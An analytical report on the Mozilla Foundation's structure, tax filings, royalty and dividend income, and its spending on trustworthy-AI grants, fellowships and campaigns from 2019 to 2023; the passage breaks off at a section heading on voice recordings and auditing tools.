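# Mozilla Foundation annual reports and spending on trustworthy AI, 2019–2024

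## Mozilla's organisations, money flows and yearly financial documents

The Mozilla Foundation is a US nonprofit in San Francisco that works for an open internet and owns the company behind the Firefox web browser. It makes grants, runs fellowships, publishes research and campaigns over the conduct of large technology companies. In 2019 it chose "trustworthy AI" as the main theme of that work. Much of the money comes from Firefox through a licence fee and is publicly reported in three yearly documents. These documents cover different sets of organisations and appear almost a year after the period they cover, and "royalties" has two different meanings in them.

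### Five organisations under one name

The Foundation is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so its donors can deduct their gifts. It owns Mozilla Corporation (the Corporation), the taxable company that makes Firefox, and MZLA Technologies Corporation, the taxable company that develops the Thunderbird email program. Mozilla Foundation's *Form 990 (2021)* (2022), its tax return for that year, lists both companies as 100% owned. In 2021, the Corporation had total income of $584.6 million and MZLA had $2.8 million.

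Mozilla later added two more organisations. It created Mozilla Ventures in 2022 to invest in young companies, with a first fund of $35 million, and launched Mozilla.ai, a start-up for open-source AI, in March 2023 with a commitment of $30 million. In *Financing an Open Internet*, Eric Muhlheim and Angela Plohman describe all five organisations as one portfolio. They write as insiders (Muhlheim is chief financial officer and Plohman is chief operating officer) and often say "Mozilla" without naming the legal entity, as when they describe "Mozilla" as the sole partner in the Ventures fund. Whichever entity provided the money, a stake in a start-up is an investment and should not be counted as a grant.

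Thunderbird's users gave MZLA $8.6 million in 2023, according to Muhlheim and Plohman. That money went to the company, not the charity, so it is not part of the $7.8 million that the Foundation received from the public, other foundations and governments combined.

### From a search company to a grantee

Most of the Mozilla Corporation's revenue comes from search companies, which pay it through commercial partnerships over search in Firefox. Google is the most important partner. The technology news site gHacks criticised Mozilla's dependence on Google in its review of the 2023 accounts, *Firefox-maker Mozilla's boosted revenue significantly in 2023* (2024).

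The Mozilla Corporation keeps nearly all of its income and spends it on software development, marketing and new products. A small part goes to its owner, the Mozilla Foundation, as a royalty for using the Foundation's trademarks. MZLA also pays the Foundation a trademark royalty. For 2021 the Corporation's royalty was $19.9 million, or about 3.4 cents per dollar of its total income, and MZLA's was $83,910. Besides the two licences, the Foundation lists only two small service agreements with its companies for that year, under which the Corporation supplied legal and other services to the Foundation and the Foundation did administrative work for MZLA. It lists no dividend, so its income from the Corporation comes as royalties. This affects how the income is taxed. The Foundation reported $18.4 million of the 2021 royalties as excluded from tax and the remaining $1.6 million as unrelated business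 revenue, on which charities generally do pay tax.

The diagram in Muhlheim and Plohman's article also shows royalties flowing to the Foundation from Ventures and Mozilla.ai. The royalties from Mozilla.ai were an aspiration, since the article describes the company as "pre-revenue". The Corporation accounted for 99.6% of the licence royalties in 2021.

The Foundation pools the royalty with donations, outside grants, government money and investment income. Form 990 has no place for matching a particular receipt to a particular grant, so a single dollar cannot be traced beyond this point. The pool pays for staff, contractors, events and overheads as well as grants, and part of it may go into reserves. One such grant was the $50,000 that Carnegie Mellon University received in 2023 to maintain and extend Zeno, a tool for evaluating machine-learning models. It appears in a copy of the 2023 return's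 data on Intellispect, a site that republishes charity filings.

The Foundation made $4.4 million in direct grants in 2021. Even if licence royalties had paid for all of them, grantees would have received only about three quarters of a cent from each dollar of the Corporation's income.

### The three documents and their dates

Mozilla Foundation's *Annual Reports and Financials* web page has an annual report, a tax return and audited accounts for each accounting year.

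Mozilla's annual report, *State of Mozilla*, covers the Foundation and its companies. It is mostly prose, and Mozilla decides which figures to include. Form 990 is the return that most US charities must file each year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Mozilla's return covers only the Foundation and follows a prescribed format, and anyone may inspect it. The consolidated accounts are audited statements that combine the Foundation with all the companies it owns.

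Mozilla's reported finances differ greatly depending on whether a document covers the whole group or the Foundation alone. For 2023, gHacks reported total expenses of $496 million, taken from the consolidated accounts. ProPublica's *Mozilla Foundation* page, which uses data from the charity's tax returns, lists $39.8 million for the Foundation alone. Net assets were $1.34 billion for the group, according to the Mozilla Foundation's consolidated accounts, and $118 million for the Foundation alone.

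Form 990 covers only the Foundation, except that charities must also report what related companies pay their directors and officers. The 2021 return therefore lists $5.6 million for the chair, Mitchell Baker, although the Foundation itself paid her nothing.

The Foundation's financial year ends on 31 December, and it files its tax return the following November. It took the automatic six-month extension for its 2021 return, which moved the deadline to 15 November 2022, and the other years fit the same pattern. The filing dates below come from Grantable's *Mozilla Foundation*, a profile on a grant-search site. The consolidated accounts come out at about the same time of year; gHacks discussed the 2023 accounts on 17 December 2024.

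| Year of the accounts | Annual report published with them | IRS received Form 990 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | *State of Mozilla 2021-2022* | 14 November 2022 |
| 2022 | *State of Mozilla 2022-2023* | 15 November 2023 |
| 2023 | *State of Mozilla 2023-2024* | 15 November 2024 |
| 2024 | *State of Mozilla 2025* | 17 November 2025 |

The reports' titles are a poor guide to the period they cover. On an older version of its list, the Mozilla Foundation called the 2022 report *State of Mozilla 2022* and added the second year later. The double dates do reflect the contents. Muhlheim and Plohman give financial figures for 2023, but also cover the Corporation's restructuring in early 2024 and the plans of Nabiha Syed, who became the Foundation's executive director in April 2024. Mozilla published *State of Mozilla 2025* with the 2024 accounts and used it to set out spending for 2026, so the gap there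 is even wider. A reader who compares an achievement from one of these reports with the expenses in the accompanying accounts may match it to the wrong year's spending. It is safer to file each report under the year of its accounts and date the activities separately.

### Program spending and direct grants

On Form 990, a charity divides its expenses among programs, management and fundraising. Program spending is the part the Foundation assigns to its charitable work. It includes salaries, contractors, travel and events for that work.

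Part III of the form contains a description and a total for each program. The Foundation uses three headings:

- Leadership development covers fellowships and awards, including the staff who run them.
- Movement building covers campaigns, consumer guides and public mobilisation. The *Privacy Not Included* buyer's guide, which rates products on how they treat personal data, belongs here.
- Agenda setting covers research and publications, such as the *Internet Health Report*.

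Direct grants, a much narrower measure, are the money that the Foundation pays to outside organisations and individuals. They appear on the first three lines of Part IX, the form's table of expenses. Line 1 is for US organisations and governments, line 2 for individuals in the United States, and line 3 for all foreign recipients. Part III also has a space for the grants within each program, so the totals in the two parts can be checked against each other. For 2021, both are $4,416,000.

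Grants made up only about 39% of spending under the leadership development heading in 2021. Muhlheim and Plohman write that the money went to leadership development "through grantmaking", which could suggest that all of it was grants. However, the grant lines can omit some of what fellows receive. ProPublica lists a "fellow in residence" with $112,237 in pay among the Foundation's best-paid people for 2020, and Part IX reports such pay as compensation rather than grants.

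Two schedules at the back of the return break the grants down. Schedule I names each US organisation that received more than $5,000, with the amount and purpose, and groups individuals by type of award. For example, it lists $64,800 to Allegheny College in Pennsylvania in 2021 for teaching ethics within computer science. Schedule F covers foreign grants, but the public copy omits recipients' names, so an organisation hosting a fellow abroad appears only as "South Asia" and $20,000. The regional totals at the front of Schedule F, which came to $8.9 million in 2021, include salaries, events and consultants outside the United States as well as grants.

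Grant databases have the same gaps. Grantable counts grants from the itemised lists and leaves out grants to individuals. Its "annual giving" figure for 2021 is $2.6 million, close to line 1 of Part IX but well below the $4.4 million on all three lines combined.

### Two lines called "Royalties"

ProPublica's site lists the Foundation's royalties as "$0" for 2024 and for every earlier year with extracted data, although the Foundation receives royalties from Firefox. The site copies the form correctly, but the Foundation leaves the royalty line in Part VIII, the table of revenue, empty. It enters its licence royalties under program service revenue, where a college would report tuition fees. The "Program Services" figure in the site's summary, $23.9 million for 2024, is therefore a better measure of the royalties. It slightly overstates them because it includes other income. In 2021 this was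 a fee from MZLA for administrative work and $37,500 for advice, together about 1% of the total. In 2023 the excess was about 3%.

The Foundation explains the classification in its later returns. In the 2023 text on Intellispect, it calls the $18,639,553 royalty a return on "program related investments", the US term for investments that a charity makes chiefly to advance its mission. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Mozilla Foundation* has the same wording for the $19,338,882 of 2022. On this reasoning, software that keeps web browsing and email open to the public is part of the charitable work, so a fee from the companies that make it is program income. The position is coherent, but anyone who reads only a summary won't see the link to Firefox.

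The Mozilla Foundation's consolidated accounts list "royalties" of $494.9 million for 2023 and $498 million for 2024. This is mainly the search income that the Corporation earns. It excludes the licence royalty, because consolidation treats the group as one business and cancels payments between its members. A reader who took the 2023 figure for the Foundation's own royalty income would overstate that income by a factor of about 27.

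### What Mozilla means by trustworthy AI

Mozilla's definition of trustworthy AI goes back to a 2019 draft issue brief, archived on MozillaWiki, Mozilla's public working site. The brief deals with AI in consumer technology and sets two conditions, that "human agency is a core part of how AI is built and integrated" and that companies face accountability that is enforced. Because neither condition is technical, the definition can cover research on a video site's recommendations, a privacy campaign or an ethics course for programmers, as long as the work involves AI.

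That breadth makes the spending hard to measure. In 2019 Mozilla set a target of devoting about 60% of its movement-building program resources to the theme, but readers can't check that share in Form 990 because its three headings group work by method, not subject. In the 2022 descriptions on Cause IQ, leadership development includes both a fund to reduce bias in AI and support for digital rights activists in Africa. Movement building covers a privacy guide for shoppers as well as Common Voice, a collection of donated voice recordings that developers can use to train speech software.

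Muhlheim and Plohman write that all three program areas in 2023 "tied back to the Foundation's overall focus on trustworthy AI". That may be a fair statement of strategy, but counting all program spending as AI spending gives only an upper limit, since the same year's programs also included general campaigning on privacy. Adding up the grants with a stated AI purpose gives a lower limit, though it misses staff time and campaign costs, and some stated purposes are too vague to classify. For example, the Foundation listed the purpose of its largest US grant of 2021, $375,000 to the New Venture Fund, only as "discretionary".

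## 2019 to 2021: trustworthy AI becomes the Foundation's main theme

The Foundation took about a year to settle on its theme. In the third quarter of 2018, staff drafted between five and ten possible goals, according to the planning archive on MozillaWiki. They collected comments at the Mozilla Festival, the Foundation's annual event, and discussed the goals with the board that November. They first called the chosen subject "machine decision making". In the first half of 2019 they interviewed experts, reviewed the literature and worked out what they wanted to change. By then the goal had become trustworthy AI.

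The new theme built on a 2018 theme about personal data and took over its budget target, about 60% of "movement building program resources" over the next few years. That phrase could mean all three program headings on Form 990 or only the one called movement building, which covers campaigns and consumer guides. The wider meaning fits better because the archive describes a theme running through fellowships, campaigns and "thought leadership", which together cover all three headings. Applied to 2019 spending, the target comes to $9.7 million on the wider meaning and $2.9 million on the narrower one. Mark Surman, the Foundation's executive director, later wrote only that "a growing percentage" of its research, grantmaking and advocacy went to the theme.

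In May 2020 Mozilla published a white paper with its theory of change, the steps by which it expected its work to alter how companies use AI. The goals were the two conditions of its 2019 definition, human agency and corporate accountability, and Mozilla planned to reach them by four routes: the people who build AI, new products, consumer demand and regulation. *State of Mozilla 2019–2020* gives examples of all four. Mozilla paid for ethics teaching in computer science degrees, planned support for data cooperatives, organised petitions against large companies and advised on the EU's planned Digital Services Act. All four routes depend on someone outside Mozilla, such as a lecturer, a company or a legislature, taking the last step, so the spending is much easier to count than the results.

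### Income and spending over the three years

In 2019 the Foundation spent $926,393 on agenda setting, $4,853,516 on advocacy (the movement-building heading) and $10,387,096 on leadership development. It received $15,858,258 in licence royalties from the Corporation, 56% of its revenue, and raised $11.7 million from donors and other funders. The table compares these figures with those for 2020 and 2021. The 2020 figures come from the tax data on ProPublica, which have no program headings or grant lines.

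| $ million | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 28.4 | 26.5 | 30.7 |
| Licence royalties | 15.9 | up to 16.5 | 20.0 |
| Donations and outside grants | 11.7 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Total expenses | 21.9 | 18.2 | 23.3 |
| Program spending | 16.2 | – | 17.1 |
| Leadership development | 10.4 | – | 11.1 |
| Surplus | 6.5 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| Net assets at year end | 53.4 | 64.5 | 74.5 |

The Foundation's expenses fell 17% in 2020, the first full year of the new theme. Salaries and executive pay hardly changed, so nearly all of the $3.7 million drop came from other costs, such as grants, contractors, travel and events. The pandemic, which pushed Mozilla's events online, probably explains part of the drop. The Foundation ran a surplus in each year from 2019 to 2021, totaling $22.2 million, about five times its direct grants in 2021.

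The Foundation's reliance on the Corporation grew over the same period. Licence royalties reached 65% of its revenue in 2021, while donations and outside grants were 15% lower than in 2019. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, lists the Ford Foundation, the Omidyar Network and Schmidt Futures among Mozilla's funding partners. The royalty seems to be a steady share of the Corporation's sales. It was 3.4% of the $465 million that the Corporation earned from royalties, subscriptions and advertising in 2019, and 3.4% of the Corporation's total income in 2021. The Foundation's budget therefore rises and falls with the search deals. One customer, almost certainly Google, provided 86% of the group's customer revenue in 2020 and 83% in 2021, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Independent Auditors’ Report and Consolidated Financial Statements*.

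### A worked reading of the 2021 return

Mozilla Foundation's *Form 990* (2022), the return for 2021, has the figures needed to trace the Foundation's money from income to grantees. The Foundation reports licence royalties of $20,011,978 out of total revenue of $30,686,124.

The "public support percentage" in Schedule A is 76.45%, which seems to contradict this. The IRS uses that percentage to decide whether a charity has a broad enough base of donors, and the calculation excludes income from the charity's own program activities. For the five years to 2021, the excluded income was $73.5 million, most of it licence royalties. Including it in the denominator would lower the percentage to 34%.

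Program spending was $17,083,369, or 73% of all expenses. Leadership development took $11,053,298 of it, movement building $5,241,546 and agenda setting $788,525. Part IX of the form divides the same total by type of cost:

| Program spending in 2021 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pay, benefits and payroll taxes | $8,005,723 | 47% |
| Direct grants | $4,416,000 | 26% |
| Fees for outside services | $3,271,498 | 19% |
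| Conferences and meetings | $722,551 | 4% |
| Other costs | $667,597 | 4% |

Staff therefore cost nearly twice as much as grants, so program spending is a poor guide to how much money the Foundation gives away. The staff costs are not necessarily wasteful, because the main expense of a campaign or a buyer's guide is people's time.

Of the direct grants, $2,596,075 went to US organisations, $342,122 to individuals in the United States and $1,477,803 to recipients abroad. All but $58,500 of the money came under leadership development. Sorting the itemised grants in Schedules I and F by their stated purpose gives a clearer picture, and the amounts add up to within $5,000 of the total:

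| Stated purpose, 2021 | Amount | Share of direct grants |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Computer Science | $1,075,404 | 24% |
| Fellowships, including payments to host organisations | $1,002,263 | 23% |
| Discretionary | $789,000 | 18% |
| Data Futures Lab | $550,000 | 12% |
| Community building | $352,641 | 8% |
| Feminist tech ecosystem | $300,000 | 7% |
| Mozilla Technology Fund | $233,390 | 5% |
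| Other | $108,500 | 2% |

None of these purposes mentions AI, so a count by stated purpose comes to zero, which is plainly too low. Surman's description of trustworthy AI is broader, and includes both ethics teaching for programmers and "new ways to put people in charge of their data". The second phrase fits the Data Futures Lab, which funds trials of products whose users control their data collectively. Together, the Lab and Responsible Computer Science account for $1.6 million, or 37% of direct grants. Some fellows and discretionary grantees surely worked on AI too, but the form has no details of their projects.

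Very little of the money went to regulation, one of the four routes in the white paper. The Mozilla Foundation reported spending $45,484 on lobbying in 2021, which included helping former fellows to lobby in Washington and discussing possible transparency laws with policymakers. But the tax definition of lobbying is narrow, so research reports with advice for legislators may count as ordinary program work.

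### The claim of $10 million a year

In the 2019–2020 report, Surman writes that Mozilla "invests approximately $10M each year in grants and fellowships" for people working on the health of the internet. Direct grants in 2021 were less than half that amount.

The Foundation gave at most $5.3 million in grants in 2020. That is the total the consolidated accounts show for "grants and donations" by the whole group, including the Corporation. In 2021 the group's figure was $5.4 million, about $1 million more than the Foundation's own grants. The annual report gives no grant total for 2019, only the $10.4 million for leadership development, which also covered staff and that year's Mozilla Festival. If grants had made up about 39% of that spending, as they did in 2021, they would have come to $4.1 million.

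Payments to fellows outside the grant lines could in principle explain the gap. Besides the "fellow in residence" of 2020, ProPublica lists a "senior fellow" who was paid $140,025 in 2018. Other fellows may have worked as contractors. The Foundation's best-paid contractor in 2021 was Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, which received $874,286. The return doesn't list the freelancers paid through it.

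Most of the fellowships in the 2021 return are already grants. Five fellows in the United States received $336,122 in total, and fifteen abroad received $486,177. Nine organisations outside the United States received about $20,000 each for hosting a fellow. The amounts per person varied widely. Two fellows in Canada or Mexico shared $203,492, while four in sub-Saharan Africa shared $71,905, though their fellowships may have differed in length.

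To bring the 2021 total up to $10 million, another $5.6 million would have to be fellows' pay recorded as salaries or contractors' fees. That isn't credible, because it is half of everything the programs spent on staff and outside services, and that spending also had to cover the campaigners, the researchers and the people who ran the grant programs. Surman's figure is close to the whole leadership-development budget and was probably a rounded version of it. It fairly describes what the Foundation spent on supporting fellows and grantees, including overheads, but it is about twice what they received.

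A second statement in the same report has a similar problem. Angela Plohman and Roxi Wen, then the Corporation's chief financial officer, write that most of the $11.7 million raised in 2019 went to "fund Fellows and other organizations within the movement". That would mean at least $5.9 million from outside money alone, which is well above the Foundation's direct grants from all sources in 2021.

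### Changes at Ring, Zoom, Apple and Facebook

Mozilla's firmest claims of success are about companies that changed a product. In early 2020, the press reported that criminals were taking over Amazon's Ring home cameras to spy on and harass people. Almost 10,000 people signed a Mozilla petition for two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Ring had made it compulsory by February, and Mozilla wrote that the petition had worked.

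Compulsory two-factor login helps Ring's customers, but the sequence of events doesn't show that the petition caused it. Amazon was already facing a lot of bad publicity about a security failure with an obvious remedy, and might well have acted anyway. Mozilla offers no evidence from inside Amazon, such as a meeting or a company statement that mentioned the campaign.

Mozilla's influence on Zoom is also unclear. The video-calling company had planned to offer full encryption, which stops outsiders from listening in, only to paying users, but changed course in 2020. Mozilla shares the credit with other organisations, a more modest claim than it makes about Ring. Zoom also had strong commercial reasons to repair its reputation, as it had millions of new users and a string of publicised security problems. Mozilla gathered 20,000 signatures before Apple let people refuse tracking in each app.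 Apple already sold its phones partly on privacy, so it is also unknown how much the petition influenced the decision.

These three victories concern passwords, encryption and advertising rather than AI, and belong to the Foundation's older work on privacy and security.

A campaign aimed at Facebook and Twitter comes closer to the new theme because it dealt with software that chooses what people see. In October 2020, Mozilla and more than 6,000 supporters asked Facebook to turn off its group recommendations before the US election, and Twitter to turn off its list of trending topics. Facebook did so, but Mozilla doesn't report that Twitter did. Mozilla did not claim credit for Facebook's decision, and it asked the company to let independent researchers measure the effect. Mozilla was right to ask what difference the change had made, and it could have asked the same about its other campaigns.

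### YouTube volunteers, artists and computer science teachers

Mozilla's largest AI research project in these years relied on volunteers. In 2020 it released RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let people report YouTube recommendations they regretted watching. Surman wrote that over 25,000 people had helped "to collect misinformation on YouTube" for a study due in early 2021. "Misinformation" doesn't quite cover what people could report, since they might regret watching a violent or tedious video that contained nothing false.

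The number of volunteers measures activity and isn't a finding about YouTube. Volunteers who install such an extension probably worry more about recommendations than most viewers do. Their reports can prove that YouTube recommends harmful videos and give researchers examples to examine, but they can't on their own establish how often an ordinary viewer sees one. In its 2021 return, the Foundation lists recruiting "thousands of YouTube users" among its accomplishments but doesn't mention a result or a change at YouTube.

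The Creative Media Awards paid artists and designers to explain AI and its unintended consequences to the public. Mozilla reports two finished works from 2020, *TheirTube* and *In Event of Moon Disaster*, and an upcoming $245,000 round for Black artists exploring AI and racial justice. The awards clearly fall within the trustworthy AI theme, but Mozilla cites no audience research to show whether they changed anyone's understanding of AI.

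The European AI Fund is also clearly about AI. Mozilla and several other funders launched it in 2020 with a combined €4.6 million to build up expertise among civil society organisations. Mozilla doesn't state its own share, and the 2021 return doesn't settle it, because it lists four "discretionary" grants, worth $384,000 in total, to European organisations it doesn't name. The fund's results would depend on what the organisations did with the money.

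The Responsible Computer Science Challenge, which pays universities to teach ethics as part of computer science degrees, is the best-documented program. In 2021 the Foundation funded it at 17 US institutions, including Harvard, Berkeley and Miami Dade College. Most received between $50,000 and $65,000, and the University of Utah received $162,000. The Foundation reports these payments precisely, but not how many courses changed or how many students took them. Any effect on the software those students later write would take years to appear and would be very hard to separate from the effects of the rest of their education. The program is also only loosely linked to AI, since a course on ethics in computing may also cover privacy, accessibility or working conditions.

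*State of Mozilla 2021–2022*, the annual report published with the 2021 accounts, adds little about results. It lists eight achievements of the previous year, but only one concerns trustworthy AI, which is that the *Internet Health Report* had "lifted up" the work of people making AI more trustworthy. The other seven range from cookie blocking in Firefox to fighting misinformation in Kenya. Much of the rest of the report profiles new staff, start-up founders and fellows. One of them is Crystal Lee, a senior fellow in the Responsible Computer Science Challenge who was about to become an assistant professor at MIT. Lee says the Mozilla projects helped to "sharpen" ideas about changing the culture of technology through teaching. This is believable, but it is the experience of one fellow whom Mozilla chose to feature.

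## 2022 and 2023: program spending grows and investment income surges

The Foundation spent $22.0 million on its programs in 2022, 29% more than in 2021, and about $26 million in 2023. Its revenue more than doubled between 2021 and 2023, even though donations and licence royalties fell. The growth came from investment income, most of which was probably money from Mozilla's own companies.

### More spending, but little of the increase in grants

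The 2022 program figures come from the text of that year's return, which Cause IQ reproduces. The 2023 figures are rounded amounts from Muhlheim and Plohman. Subtracting them from the total expenses on ProPublica leaves the cost of management and fundraising.

| $ million | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership development | 14.1 | 17.2 | +22% |
| Movement building | 6.6 | 6.2 | −6% |
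| Agenda setting | 1.4 | 2.6 | +92% |
| Program spending | 22.0 | 26.0 | +18% |
| Management and fundraising | 8.3 | 13.8 | +67% |
| Total expenses | 30.3 | 39.8 | +32% |

The headings overlap. The 2023 return describes the Mozilla Festival (MozFest) as movement building, but the audited accounts list donors' money for that year's festival under leadership development. Small changes in a heading's total may therefore reflect bookkeeping.

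The rise in management and fundraising costs is too large for that explanation. These costs made up 35% of all expenses in 2023, up from 27% in the two years before. Executive pay doubled to $3.3 million, and the Foundation paid $624,700 to Russell Reynolds, an executive search firm that was among its five best-paid contractors. Some of this money was probably spent on setting up Mozilla's new companies and finding people to run them, rather than on the Foundation's own programs.

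According to the copy of its return on Intellispect, the Foundation gave $5,981,253 in direct grants in 2023: $3,789,980 to US organisations, $98,270 to individuals in the United States and $2,093,003 to recipients abroad. That was 35% more than in 2021, but grants fell from 26% to 23% of program spending. Direct grants account for only $1.6 million of the $16.5 million rise in the Foundation's annual expenses over those two years.

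The Mozilla Foundation's consolidated accounts, which cover the whole group, report $6.388 million for "grants and fellowships" in 2023, $407,000 more than the Foundation's tax return. The difference could be grants by the group's companies, or payments to fellows that the tax return records as wages or fees. The group's total for 2022 was $5.429 million, so the Foundation's own grants were at most that much. If the gap between the two figures in 2022 was between $407,000, as in 2023, and $1 million, as in 2021, the Foundation gave between $4.4 million and $5.0 million in 2022.

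### Why the royalty share fell

The Foundation appeared to become much less dependent on Firefox, as licence royalties fell from 65% of its revenue in 2021 to 39% in 2022 and 29% in 2023.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $49,747,841 | $64,660,933 |
| Licence royalties | $19,338,882 | $18,639,553 |
| Donations and outside grants | $9,075,862 | $7,821,194 |
| Investment income | $20,900,277 | $37,574,982 |
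| Royalties as a share of revenue | 39% | 29% |
| The same share without investment income | 67% | 69% |

The last row shows royalties as a share of total revenue excluding investment income. For 2023, that is $18.6 million divided by $27.1 million, or about 69%, up slightly from 66% in 2021.

The royalties the Corporation paid the Foundation fell because the group's search royalties fell, from $510 million in 2022 to $495 million in 2023. The Corporation's fee was about 3.7% of those search royalties in both years. One customer provided 85% of the group's customer revenue in 2023, up from 81% in 2022.

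The Foundation reported surpluses of $19.5 million in 2022 and $24.8 million in 2023. Without investment income, its expenses would have exceeded its revenue by $1.4 million in 2022 and $12.8 million in 2023.

### Dividends from Mozilla's companies

The Foundation's investment income rose from $0.5 million to $20.9 million in 2022, which the change in investment strategy described by Muhlheim and Plohman can't explain because it came at the end of that year. Mozilla then stopped keeping its reserves only in safe, easily sold bonds and began to aim for a return above inflation. Muhlheim and Plohman call the results "a robust contributor to our bottom line in 2023", though they are describing the reserves of the whole group.

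Markets can't have been the main source of the Foundation's investment income in 2022. According to the Mozilla Foundation's consolidated accounts, the whole group earned $9.4 million in interest and dividends from outside that year. That figure excludes any dividend from the Corporation to the Foundation, because consolidation cancels payments between the companies. Even if all $9.4 million had belonged to the Foundation, at least $11.5 million of its $20.9 million must have come from inside the group. Gains on shares or bonds don't explain the difference, because Form 990 reports gains on sales separately ($1,195) and leaves paper gains out of revenue.

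The true amount was probably about $20 million. The group earned less than 1% on its cash and investments in 2022, and at that rate the Foundation's assets would have produced under $1 million.

The same test is inconclusive for 2023, because the group's outside interest and dividends came to $47.3 million, more than the Foundation's $37.6 million. But the Foundation held only about 8% of the group's assets. To earn $37.6 million from markets, it would have needed 79% of the group's interest and dividends. That would have been a return of about 34% on its total assets, compared with about 4% for the group as a whole. At the group's rate, the Foundation would have earned a little over $4 million, which leaves about $33 million from Mozilla's companies.

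These are estimates; the exact dividends should appear in Schedule R of each return, where charities list payments from companies they control. Board slides attributed to the Mozilla Foundation (2022) describe a $20 million dividend from the Corporation to the Foundation, due to go to the Corporation's board for approval on 10 May 2022. The slides are marked confidential and were reposted on a personal website, and their origin is unconfirmed. The amount is close to the estimate from the audited accounts, but the slides predate the vote, so they can't show that the Corporation paid the dividend.

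If the estimates are right, royalties and dividends together supplied about 80% of the Foundation's revenue in both years. The Foundation was therefore relying on its companies more than in 2021, even though the royalty share fell to 29%, because it was also receiving dividends from them.

According to the 2022 slides, the dividend was to pay for starting Mozilla Ventures and Mozilla.ai, so the programs did not necessarily have an extra $20 million or $33 million to spend. A second set of slides from the same website, attributed to the Mozilla Foundation (2024) and equally unconfirmed, leaves the large investment income out of its revenue table for the Foundation's programs. The table lists revenue of $29.0 million for 2022 and a forecast of $27.8 million for 2023, far below the totals on the tax returns. The 67% and 69% figures are more useful for judging how much the grants and campaigns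 depend on Firefox.

### Mozilla Ventures and Mozilla.ai

The sums for the two new companies, $35 million for the Ventures fund and $30 million for Mozilla.ai, total almost eleven times the direct grants of 2023. By late 2024 Ventures had invested $12.7 million in 45 companies on four continents, an average of about $275,000 each. The average grant to a US organisation itemised on the 2023 return was $92,000.

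Neither commitment is grantmaking, and the accounting treatment differs. The Foundation records a grant as an expense, but an investor records a stake in a company as an asset, whose value can change. The Foundation's 2023 balance sheet, for instance, includes $8.7 million of program-related investments. In *Evolving Together*, Surman (2024) hopes that the venture investments will produce returns to support Mozilla's mission, whereas a funder does not expect returns from a grant to a university.

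Mozilla owns Mozilla.ai outright, unlike the Ventures investments, so money the Foundation puts into it stays within the group until the company spends it on staff, computing or other costs. Committing money is also not the same as spending it, and Muhlheim and Plohman describe Mozilla.ai as still recruiting and working on exploratory projects.

Ventures and Mozilla.ai may still do more for trustworthy AI than the grants, because a successful open-source product could reach far more people than a university course. In 2024, however, Surman acknowledged that Mozilla still lacked a real AI product and had not gained a strong enough position in the field.

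### "All of this tied back" to trustworthy AI

Muhlheim and Plohman wrote that "all of this" tied back to trustworthy AI. Taken literally, that covers the full $26 million for 2023, including MozFest, consumer campaigns, and the salaries of the people who ran them, which would be well above the target of about 60% that Mozilla set in 2019. Surman was more cautious in the same annual report, writing that the Foundation shifted "most" of its philanthropic and advocacy work to the theme.

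Both statements can be true, because a program can be connected with AI without being mainly about it. In its 2023 return, the Foundation describes its leadership development grants as making AI more trustworthy "and the internet healthier".

Some of the work in the 2024 slides is only loosely related to trustworthy AI. One of the advocacy team's highlights of 2023 was a petition with 90,040 signatures against browser censorship in France, which has no obvious link to AI. Another was an edition of *Privacy Not Included* on how carmakers collect data about drivers. The slides connect it to trustworthy AI by calling strong data protection laws "a key component of AI regulation". That argument is reasonable, since AI systems run on data, but it would also make almost any privacy campaign since the 1990s count as work on trustworthy AI.

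A stricter count could start with the money that outside donors gave for named projects. In 2023 the Foundation spent $2.5 million of this money on the Responsible Computing Challenge (the later name of its program for ethics in computer science), $1.5 million on the voice-data project Common Voice and $1.3 million on the Data Futures Lab. The total of $5.4 million was 21% of program spending. This figure is too low because it leaves out AI work that the Foundation paid for from its general funds, although a sceptic might object that an ethics course is not an AI project. The real share is between 21% and 100%, and the Foundation publishes nothing that would narrow the range much.

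The stated purposes of grants had become more informative since 2021, when none mentioned AI. In 2023 the Foundation gave $15,000 to the organisation Changing Expectations for "closing the AI education gap", and $150,000 each to Adelphi and Bucknell universities to integrate "responsible computing and ethics".

### Fellows, universities and African projects

According to the 2024 slides, the Foundation awarded more than $6.4 million to over 130 projects in 2023, or roughly $49,000 per project. The total is close to the $6.388 million in the consolidated accounts and about $0.4 million above the direct grants on the tax return. Awards and payments can differ in a given year because the Foundation can promise money in one year and pay it in the next. Eight open calls attracted 1,953 applications, far more than the Foundation could fund.

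The slides also report 17 fellows who "shaped the public narrative about trustworthy AI", but they include no measure of that effect. The accounts show part of the cost. The Foundation spent $1.8 million of donors' money on its two named fellowship programs in 2022 and $1.0 million in 2023. At the end of 2023, it still held $2.8 million that donors had given for those fellowships.

Teaching was a larger expense. According to the slides, the Responsible Computing Challenge supported 33 universities in Kenya, India and the United States with $2.7 million in 2023, up from 17 US institutions in 2021. Surman writes that the program has "gathered" more than 36,000 teachers and students across three continents and demonstrates that human values and computer science can be taught together. That attendance is adequate evidence that they can be taught together, but it is still unknown whether the courses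 affect the software that students later write.

Surman also says that the money for the Challenge came from the Corporation's revenue, but the accounts suggest that much of it came from outside donors. In 2023 the Foundation spent $2.5 million of donors' money on the program, which was four times as much as in 2022 and nearly as much as the $2.7 million in the slides.

The Africa Innovation Mradi, Mozilla's program for eastern and southern Africa, involved much less donor money, at $105,000 in 2022 and $94,000 in 2023. It included the "In Real Life Fund" for digital and human rights, and the Mozilla Foundation announced the fund's first grantees on Africa Day in May 2023. One project was a virtual support network for LGBTQI+ people, which may well be a good use of a small grant but is hard to describe as work on AI.

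Mozilla also held a MozFest event in Kenya that year. Attendance was 370 according to one of the 2024 slides and 300 according to two others. The Foundation presents the event as evidence that three years of relationship-building had succeeded, and says it could not have brought together such a range of people in 2019. That is plausible, but interest in AI had grown everywhere by 2023, so a well-funded newcomer might have attracted a similar group.

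The Foundation seems to have known that it needed better evidence. Its goals for 2022, listed in that year's slides, included testing a way to measure the effects of the Responsible Computing Challenge and the Mradi because "we need systems to better understand our impact". The attendance figures, award totals and student numbers above are Mozilla's own counts, not an outside evaluator's.

### Voice recordings, auditing tools and car privacy

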